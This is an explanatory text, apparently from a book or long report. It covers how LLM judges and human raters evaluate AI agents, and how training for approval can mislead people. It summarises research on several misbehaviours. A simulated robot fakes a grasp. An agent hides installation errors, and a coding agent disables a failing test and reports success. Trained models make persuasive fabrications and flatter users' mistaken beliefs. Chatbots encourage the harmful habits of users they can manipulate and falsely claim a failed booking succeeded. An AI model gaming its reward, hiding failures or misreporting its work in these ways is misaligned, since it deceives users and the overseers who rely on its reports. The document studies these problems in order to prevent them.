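A language model can judge the same 1,019 attempts much more cheaply than people can. At May 2026 prices, judging them all once would cost Sun and colleagues about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8, $45 with GPT-5.5, or $1.36 with a small model they had trained for the purpose. The 800 human hours would cost $12,000 even at BASALT's intended wage of $15 an hour.

Having people rate every attempt during training is impractical. Sun and colleagues describe a modest training run with 200 updates, each using 16 tasks and 16 attempts per task. The run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $2,300 from GPT-5.5 or $68 from their small model. At 47 minutes per verdict, people would need about 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

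The savings are only useful if the verdicts are accurate enough. Of the 27 judges in the main comparison, the best matched the human labels on 89.7% of attempts. On 284 especially difficult attempts, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, it matched them 69.7% of the time. About 70% of those attempts were failures, so a program that always answered "fail" would have done about as well.

About three-quarters of the judges' errors came from leniency towards failed attempts, so a typical judge would tend to overstate an agent's success rate.

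Using several judges does little to solve this. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of attempts, but a majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because the judges tended to be fooled by the same attempts.

Some error is random. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same attempt, with a setting that lets its answers vary, 6–9% of the verdicts changed. These changes mostly cancel out in an average over a thousand attempts, but they matter more when somebody acts on a single verdict, for example to decide whether an agent's refund should go through.

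A bigger or more expensive model is not always a better judge. Jang and colleagues compared the verdicts of six AI judges with human verdicts on 128 phone-agent attempts. GPT-5.4 Mini's agreement with the human verdicts had a kappa of 0.77, while the full-size GPT-5.4 had the lowest kappa of the six, at 0.51. The larger model was stricter than people, passing 20% of attempts when people passed 35%.

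### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

GPT-5.4 Mini agreed with people on 89% of those attempts. Four annotators divided the 128 attempts between them, so each attempt received only one human verdict. It is hard to tell whether 89% is high enough to use without knowing how often a second person would have agreed with the first.

In 2025, Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test for this decision. It requires at least three people to rate the same sample of attempts. The evaluator leaves out one person and checks whether the judge's verdicts or that person's are closer to those of the others. Holding both to the same standard removes the advantage a judge gets when a study compares it with labels that people have already discussed and corrected.

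Suppose Ana and two other raters have each judged 100 attempts. The evaluator compares Ana's ratings and the judge's ratings with those of the other two raters. Ana and the judge match them equally well on 86 attempts, the judge matches them better on 8, and Ana matches them better on 6. The judge therefore does at least as well as Ana on 94 attempts, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 92.

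Because the judge is much cheaper than Ana, it can win the comparison even if it scores slightly below her. The evaluator sets an allowance in advance, say 10 points, and subtracts it from Ana's 92%. The judge's 94% is significantly above the resulting 82%, so it wins. With no allowance, a 2-point lead on 100 attempts would be too small to count. The evaluator repeats this for each person, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

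Setting the allowance means weighing money against risk. Calderon and colleagues recommend a larger one when the judge would replace experts, because their time costs more. That makes sense for a study comparing two shopping assistants, but it is harder to justify where an expert may be hired for the rare cases in which they disagree with everyone else.

A judge can also pass by repeating mistakes that all the human raters make, so the evaluator still needs reference items with confirmed results.

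The test should cover each question on the form separately. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the automatic judge picked the same overall winner as the majority of engineers in 39 of 40 cases, but it matched them on individual questions only 75% of the time. It agreed with them in 39 of 40 cases on whose measures were more relevant, but in only 20 of 40 on whose plan was better.

Subjectivity is unlikely to explain the low figure for plans, although Zhou and colleagues say it does. In their data, any two engineers agreed about the plans 97% of the time on average. The engineers seem to have shared a clear standard that the judge did not apply. A developer who used this judge to choose between two systems would usually have chosen the one the engineers preferred, but the judge's advice on improving the plans would have been unreliable.

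Results for one agent may not carry over to another either. On 128 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, the judge in Jang and colleagues' study passed 39% and people passed 35%. On 32 attempts by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge passed 41% and people passed 47%. The judge's kappa was 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.60 for a third agent, GPT-5.4 Mini. With only 32 attempts, the 6-point gap is two verdicts, so the switch from lenient to strict may be chance. But if the judge really is lenient towards one agent and strict towards another, it could rank them in the wrong order.

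### Combining cheap verdicts with a few human ones

Evaluators can use both human raters and an automatic judge. Milani and colleagues suggest automatic evaluation for quick feedback while developing an agent, but insist on human raters for the final comparison.

Human ratings and an automatic judge's ratings can also be combined into one score. Suppose an automatic judge rates 2,000 attempts by one agent and passes 50%. People and the judge then both rate another 200 attempts, chosen at random. Of these, the judge passes 49% and people pass 42%. The judge's pass rate appears to be 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 50% minus 7 points, or 43%.

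This method, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, removes the judge's average bias and keeps some of the benefit of the larger sample. Suppose that, among the 200 attempts people rated, the judge passed 20 that people failed and failed 6 that people passed. The margin of error is then about 5.4 points. With the 200 human ratings alone it would be 6.8 points, and people would have to rate about 125 more attempts to bring it down to 5.4. At 47 minutes an attempt, the judge saves people about 98 hours of rating. At 10 cents a verdict, it costs $220.

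More automatic verdicts would help little. The judge in this example is wrong on 13% of attempts, and the evaluator needs the human ratings to estimate how far those errors cancel out. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, the 200 human ratings would be no more informative than about 390 human ratings without the judge. Improving on that would require a more accurate judge or more human ratings.

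The correction also depends on choosing the human-rated attempts at random. If people rate only the attempts that look suspicious, they will find more errors than usual, and the evaluator will subtract too much. A judge's error rate may differ between agents, so each agent needs its own random sample.

People's time is often most useful on difficult attempts, and an evaluator can direct it there without losing the random sample. Sun and colleagues built a training set by having several judges rate each attempt and keeping the roughly 85% on which the judges strongly agreed. A developer collecting training data can discard the rest, but an evaluator has to keep them because they are likely to include many of the hardest attempts. The evaluator can send them to people to rate.

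If 1,000 attempts split in the same proportions, people would rate the 150 disputed ones and a random sample of, say, 100 of the other 850. The evaluator would use the sample to correct the judges' pass rate on those 850, then combine the results for the two groups, weighting them 15% and 85%. The random sample is needed because judges that make the same mistakes will agree in passing some failed attempts that look like successes. Rating 250 attempts at 47 minutes each would take about 196 hours, compared with 783 hours for all 1,000.

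## How training for approval can defeat its purpose

In RLHF, a reward model does most of the scoring, and the agent learns to do whatever that model scores highly. At first, this usually improves the agent's work. But if training continues, the agent may find behaviour that scores highly although nobody wanted it, or behaviour that raters like only because they cannot see what is wrong with it.

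### The 2017 method

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. The agents had to learn what the task was from human choices.

Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. An answer took three to five seconds, so a whole task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Three processes ran side by side:

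1. The agent acted in the game, and a learning algorithm adjusted it to earn a higher learned reward.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sent them to a rater.
3. The researchers' software refitted the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores. It then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two clips' totals into a predicted chance that the rater prefers one to the other.

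People occasionally click the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. Otherwise, one wrong click on an easy pair could badly distort the scores, because the model would have given that answer a probability near zero.

Raters judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the learned reward covered everything else.

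### The hand in front of the ball

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

The agent could learn to appear to grasp the ball without planning to deceive anyone. While it is still moving mostly at random, its hand will sometimes pass between the camera and the ball, which can look like a grasp in a flat image. If raters prefer those clips, the reward model gives that position a high score and training makes it more common. Raters would approve of a real grasp just as much, but the agent is less likely to produce one by chance because its fingers have to close in the right place at the right moment.

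The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The post describes only this one case and gives no success rates, but it shows that people misled by one view can judge correctly with a better one.

### Errors in the reward model and errors by raters

The reward model for the robot hand seems to have predicted the raters' judgements well, but the raters were wrong about the hand. Training can also fail when raters judge correctly but the reward model predicts their judgements poorly.

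Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play the tennis-like game Pong, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, repeating the same rally over and over. A program had answered the comparisons using the real game score, so nobody could have been fooled. The reward model had learned only from early play and had picked up just part of what the score rewards.

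More labels can correct a reward model like the one in Pong, especially if they cover the agent's latest behaviour, but they would not have corrected the robot hand. More answers from people looking through the same camera would have reinforced the reward model's high score for a hand in front of a ball. The raters needed the white lines or a second camera to judge the hand's position relative to the ball.

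Both errors can affect the same agent. Suppose a coding agent learns to write long reports. Raters may prefer long reports because they look thorough, in which case the reward model correctly predicts what raters prefer, but the raters may be misjudging the code. Or raters may have preferred a few long reports because those happened to describe better work, and the reward model learned to reward length instead. Asking people to compare a long report with a short one about the same code would help distinguish the two errors.

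### A worked example

An imperfect learned reward can help at first and later do harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to one request.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of answers before training | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Learned reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

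For a coding agent, A might be a proper repair, B a partial one, and C a change that disables the failing test and reports success. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, on which C scores very highly. Before training, this hardly matters, because C is rare and the learned reward correctly ranks A above B.

RLHF commonly maximises the learned reward minus a charge for moving away from the original model. The size of the charge is written λ (lambda), and a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The best policy under this rule gives each answer a share proportional to:

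starting share × e^(learned reward ÷ λ)

Gans works out the average quality before training and its limit under extreme optimisation. His formula also gives the values in between:

| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.2 | 64.9% | 32.2% | 2.9% | 0.575 | 0.789 |
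| 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.02 | 89.9% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 0.622 | 0.850 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality rises first because A leads B by 0.14, so even mild optimisation replaces most of the B answers with A. C leads A by only 0.02, which has little effect until optimisation is strong. Training multiplies the odds of C against A by about 1.5 at λ = 0.05 and by about 55 at λ = 0.005. The larger increase makes C the usual answer, although it began as one in fifty answers.

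True quality falls below its starting point at a λ of about 0.008, but the learned reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would still see steady progress. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers before training would give little warning, because C is so rare that a random sample of 30 answers has about a 55% chance of containing none.

The numbers are invented and don't show how often real training goes wrong. The arithmetic is the same whether the reward model failed to match the raters' judgments or accurately reproduced a mistake they all made.

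### Over-optimisation curves

This rise and fall is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have taken a very large number of ratings, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised language models to score well on the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model.

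They optimised with reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, and with best-of-n sampling, which has the unchanged language model write n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

To measure how far optimisation had shifted the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is 0 if the optimised system gives each answer as often as the original did, and it grows as the system favours answers that the original would rarely have given. For best-of-n it depends only on n, and comes to about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of this divergence, the improvement in the gold score followed these formulas:

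best-of-n: improvement = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: improvement = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the improvement later. Each method has its own values of α and β. In the best-of-n formula, improvement peaks at half the distance at which it falls back to zero. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at about 37% of the corresponding distance. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

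The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to results already seen. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing.

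In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak performance at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, so starting with a better model did not make over-optimisation come much sooner. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, as in Gans's formula, had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the result at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the finding about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

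They also used the reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the improvement grows by β × d × ln k. The estimate rests on simplifying assumptions and they did not test it, but it fits what happened in Pong when labels were collected only at the start of training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that skip the reward model and train a language model directly on people's choices. It used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the decline is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

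Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable improvement grows roughly with:

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is smaller than ln M, the developer has room to optimise further. If ln M is smaller, the number of comparisons limits improvement, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Taken literally, the rule implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable improvement by only about 40%.

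Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters. For their smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak improvement and ln M alone explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes between them. A straight line explained only 57.1%, so there is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, though the exact rate is less certain.

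The same pattern also appeared, slightly less clearly, when random errors were added that reversed about a third of the labels. This suggests that mistakes by careless raters may not change the result much.

Gao's team and Aouad's team could not have detected mistakes that human raters share, because both treated a model's judgments as the truth. Gao's team acknowledged this and cited the robot hand as an example of the problem they left out. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

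### Raters who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what happens when raters misjudge an agent because they can't see some of its work. In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software by typing commands, and the rater reads a log of the output. The agent can add a few characters to a command to discard any error messages. If the installation then fails, the log doesn't show the failure and looks the same as if the agent had never tried.

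Suppose the rater values a working installation at 6 points, no attempt at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. On finding nothing in the log, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it didn't try. The silence is therefore worth 0.2 × −6, or −1.2 points. If half of all installations fail, the agent's options compare as follows:

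| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Does not install | 0 | −1.2 |

Showing errors is best for the user, but training for approval will teach the agent to hide them. With these values, hiding an error gets the agent more approval until the rater is more than 83% sure that an agent reporting no errors is concealing a failure.

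Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent earns more approval than the truly best agent would, and raters overestimate its performance by more than they would the best agent's. "Deceptive" describes the effect on raters, whether or not the agent intends it.

Suspicious raters cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. The agent accepts a worse outcome to avoid being underestimated. In one simulation, the rater was 90% sure that silence meant a hidden failure. The best choice was to skip the installation, but the agent attempted it with errors visible because doing nothing would have looked like a cover-up.

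A second example involves NumPy, a mathematics package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. The agent can switch on a detailed log, but the rater dislikes reading it. When the simulated rater believed an empty log had only a 10% chance of meaning success, the agent produced the detailed log. When the rater put the chance at 90%, the agent skipped the installation altogether, since this left the same empty log as a successful installation. Similarly, an office worker may spend the afternoon writing up the morning's work for a distrustful manager, or do very little for a trusting one.

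The paper proves that, under its assumptions, if training for approval produces an agent that is not truly the best, and the truly best agent would not have won the most approval, then the trained agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Unlimited comparisons do not prevent this, because the reward model learns from them only how things look to the rater. The result also covers methods that train directly on choices without a separate reward model.

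The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that raters choose according to their beliefs apart from random noise, and that raters do not know how the agent tends to behave. A rater who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures could allow for it, but Lang and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic. Their simulations use tiny problems and artificial raters, so they show that the incentive exists but not how often real agents act on it.

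As a possible remedy, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests working out what the rater believed they saw and attributing their approval to that behaviour. Approval of the robot hand would then reward grasping the ball rather than blocking the view. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning program their simulated raters' exact beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three of four tests, while standard training found it in none.

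The fourth test failed because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices could not show how much they objected to the suppression. Real raters' objections are even harder to infer, because nobody can write down exactly what those raters believe.

A rater who sees a complete recording can still be wrong about what the agent will do next. For example, a rater might prefer a clip of a robot taking a short route along a ledge because they expect it to keep its balance, but if the robot is clumsier than they think, it would do better to go round. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports that researchers could change people's preferences by changing their beliefs about an agent's abilities.

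### Choosing the best-rated version

A developer can create the same pressure without training on ratings, by using best-of-n sampling with the unchanged model. In Gans's example, choosing from four answers raises average true quality from 0.743 to 0.844. Average quality falls as the batch grows beyond four, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a C. With 19 answers it is 0.741, slightly worse than making no selection, and with 100 it is 0.466.

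Gans recommends selecting outputs at the time of use when goals are likely to change, because the developer can replace the scoring standard without retraining the model. This flexibility is useful, but it does not protect against a bad standard. Aouad and colleagues found that best-of-n has the same relationship with the number of labels as a calculation that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. They compare both to picking a winner from random candidates using unreliable judgements.

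The candidates can also be whole agents. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions whose true success rates typically differ from their average by 3 percentage points, and ratings add a random error of typically 4 points. The top-rated version will appear about 9.3 points better than average but will really be only about 3.4 points better. Under Gao and colleagues' general rule for this kind of noise, the real share of an apparent lead equals the variance of the true success rates divided by the total variance of the ratings, which here is 3² ÷ (3² + 4²), or 9 ÷ 25. The developer still gains on average, though less than it seems, and can get an unbiased estimate by collecting new ratings of the winner.

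When raters share a mistake, selecting the version they approve most often can favour a worse agent. Suppose one version succeeds at 60% of tasks and admits its failures plainly, so raters approve only 10% of them. Another succeeds at 50% but writes such convincing reports that raters approve 40% of its failures. If raters also approve every success, the first version scores 64% and the second 70%. New ratings would favour the second version again because raters would make the same mistake.

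Choosing the highest-rated of a few versions once optimises for approval much less than thousands of training updates do. The effect accumulates when each winner becomes the starting point for the next round, as when a team keeps whichever change to an agent's instructions or tools raises the agent's rating.

### When human feedback beats a written reward

A hand-written reward can also miss what its designer wanted, and human judgement sometimes does better. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour. Writing a reward formula for the same trick took two hours. According to OpenAI, the formula worked but produced a much less elegant backflip.

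In the racing game Enduro, an agent learning from the game score has to pass other cars before it earns anything, and random driving rarely achieves that. Raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, so an agent trained on their choices had something to learn from much earlier. It outperformed an agent trained on the score with a similar learning algorithm, and roughly matched one trained on the score with another well-known algorithm.

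Human feedback also helped train Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Training on their choices worked better than training on the same kind of comparisons generated from the task's written reward, even though that reward already included a bonus for staying upright.

These were the exceptions. On most of the Atari games, human answers worked about as well as computer-generated ones or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer computer-generated answers. In Qbert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of that game were confusing to judge. Each human result comes from a single training run, so chance may account for some of the differences.

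In each success, raters could recognise progress in a second or two of video, and the written reward gave the agent too little guidance or was difficult to get right. The raters also kept giving feedback as the agent changed. According to Gans's analysis, if the learned reward matches true quality and the goal stays the same, training cannot lower average quality below its starting level.

The false grasp and the backflip came from the same research project. A person watching from the side can see whether a robot has turned over and landed on its foot, but a single flat image may not show whether a robot's fingers are touching a ball. For an agent that edits code or manages accounts, how far approval can be trusted depends on whether raters can inspect the files and records the agent changed.

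## Experiments in which training for approval misled people

To test whether training for approval misleads people, researchers need tasks with known correct answers, so that they can count how often people approve wrong answers before and after the training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), with 45 paid raters and about 150 hours of human judgement.

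### Two tasks with known answers

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Each problem came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

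Both models had 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues first trained them to imitate worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to raise their rewards. For the passage questions, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and a general one, trained on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Raters in a pilot study had checked programs similarly, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

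The researchers recruited 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the questions. Ten university students with experience of Python judged the programs. A practice round had removed 10 of the 45 applicants for the questions and 10 of the 20 for the programs. Raters didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training, and nobody saw the same problem twice.

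Raters had three minutes for a question and ten for a program. Reading a whole passage would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so raters could only search it for relevant parts. Those judging programs could run the code on their own tests.

Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For a verdict on a program, a rater who claimed to be certain earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong, while a rater who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong. Even a rater who was guessing would therefore do best by claiming certainty, earning $5 on average compared with $3 at 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities. Their approval rates are safer to use because they count any confidence above 50% as approval.

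Approval rose in all three set-ups, but correctness barely changed. In the table, the error rate is the share of all outputs that raters misjudged in either direction. The false approval rate covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Error rate, before and after | False approval rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
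| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Raters found the questions hard even before the model was trained. After it was trained with the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance.

Nine of the ten programming raters made more errors on the trained model's work, as did 71% and 76% of the raters in the two question set-ups, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the result. The raters didn't try less hard on the trained model's programs either, since they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The size of the effect is less certain, because the false approval rates seem to rest on roughly 100 wrong outputs per model, which would give each increase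 a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the problems. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than with the other rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led the models to produce convincing errors.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

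Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their logical errors were harder to spot. Both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more believable. It once supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

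Raters could have caught some of the model's fabrications by searching the passage, but searching didn't help when the model quoted a real sentence that seemed to support the wrong answer.

The trained programming model wrote code with more complicated branching and fewer of the small, named functions that make a program easy to follow. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. Raters could not follow the logic, so they relied on their own tests, which were often too simple to expose the fault. In one example, the worse program did better on the rater's tests. The trained model's program passed all of them but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program failed the rater's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

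No human judged programs during training, so this part of the experiment tests a hand-written imitation of human approval. The imitation was fairly good, since its verdicts correlated at 0.59 with a rater's, compared with 0.63 between two raters and 0.49 between a rater and true correctness. But a model rewarded for passing two easy tests will get better at passing easy tests, and these raters relied on easy tests. People who read code more carefully, or who have an hour instead of ten minutes, might be fooled less often.

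### The shortened passages

The question-answering results have a more serious weakness. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the published code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classed 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened versions. The reward models received no passage text.

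A model trained this way could learn to sound convincing but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each of their models favoured one letter, either A or B, choosing it about 98% of the time and writing an argument for it.

They then gave both the model and the general reward model the whole passage. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model read the whole passage.

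According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation, since people often cannot check a long text either. That fairly describes raters with three minutes, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should be unable to read the passage. The 2024 paper does not mention the shortening.

The new run shows that training can improve accuracy, but it did not include human raters, so it does not show that training stops misleading people. A model that is right 72% of the time may still become more convincing when it is wrong. If the false approval rate rose as it did in the original experiment with the general reward, from 46.7% to 70.2%, the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved would fall from about 24% to about 20%, because fewer answers would be wrong. Users would be slightly better off overall,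 but much less likely to notice any particular error.

This criticism applies less to the programming result. Chandna and colleagues found that the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They did not retrain the programming model to see how much these problems mattered. They accept that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has had this effect in released systems. But they question how often it happens when developers train on paid raters' judgements.

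The question experiment is best read as a test of what a model learns when it cannot do the task and the reward does not detect the failure. Agents face such tasks when, for example, a website is down or they lack permission to open a file. But the experiment cannot show how much ordinary training, in which most tasks are possible, would raise false approvals.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Researchers can trace it to human preferences more easily than they can trace the errors in the passage experiment, because they can write a false belief into a question and check whether answers that endorse it earn a higher reward.

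Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. If the training is light, the increase in the share of agreeing answers is approximately:

optimisation strength × share that agree × share that correct × reward gap

The reward gap is the average learned reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Optimisation strength is 1 ÷ λ in the notation used earlier for Gans's example. Suppose the reward gap and the strength are both 0.5. If 20% of a model's answers agree with the user's mistake before training, that share rises by about 4 percentage points. If only 1% do, it rises by about a quarter of a point. A biased reward therefore has less effect on a model that rarely agrees with the mistake before training, at least while training is light.

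The reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap is positive when the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are positive, so it can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. The log-odds are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.6 in the tenth. The average is about −0.09, so the learned reward would slightly favour correction.

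Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

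The next experiment used a reward model to choose the best of several ordinary answers. Choosing from a larger batch increased sycophancy on questions where the reward model tended to score agreement with the user more highly, and reduced it on the others. The same reward model can thus make a chatbot more truthful about one subject and more flattering about another, and an average over all subjects would hide this. The chatbot was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

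The reward models favoured correction on most questions, so the experiment does not show that learned rewards are sycophantic in general. The researchers also told the model which side to take when writing the 128 answers, so these may differ from what it would write without that instruction. No people rated anything in this experiment. The evidence about people comes from an earlier study of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues. According to Shapira and colleagues, that study found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities.

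Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that there will be more sycophancy when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. If they are right, training on votes from a site where visitors judge replies to their own requests would reward flattery more than training on strangers' ratings of the same replies.

### Simulated users and a failed booking

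Another weakness of user feedback is that a model can learn which users are easily pleased. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the reactions of users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, and the researchers trained it towards those that pleased users most and away from those that pleased them least. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which had already undergone safety training.

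One of the four situations involved an assistant with a booking tool. In one example, a user wants tickets to *Hamilton*, but the tool returns a database error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give poor feedback when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it cast doubt on the user's plans, or kept asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

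In another situation, people described harmful habits such as gambling or drug use and asked for support. The researchers made some users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background details and encouraged their habits, while still giving the other users sound advice.

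An ordinary evaluation could easily miss this. When 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and it takes about 150 conversations to bring that chance down to 5%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal the problem either, since the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

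Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Mixing safety examples into the training had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. After this filtering, the assistant in the booking task stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

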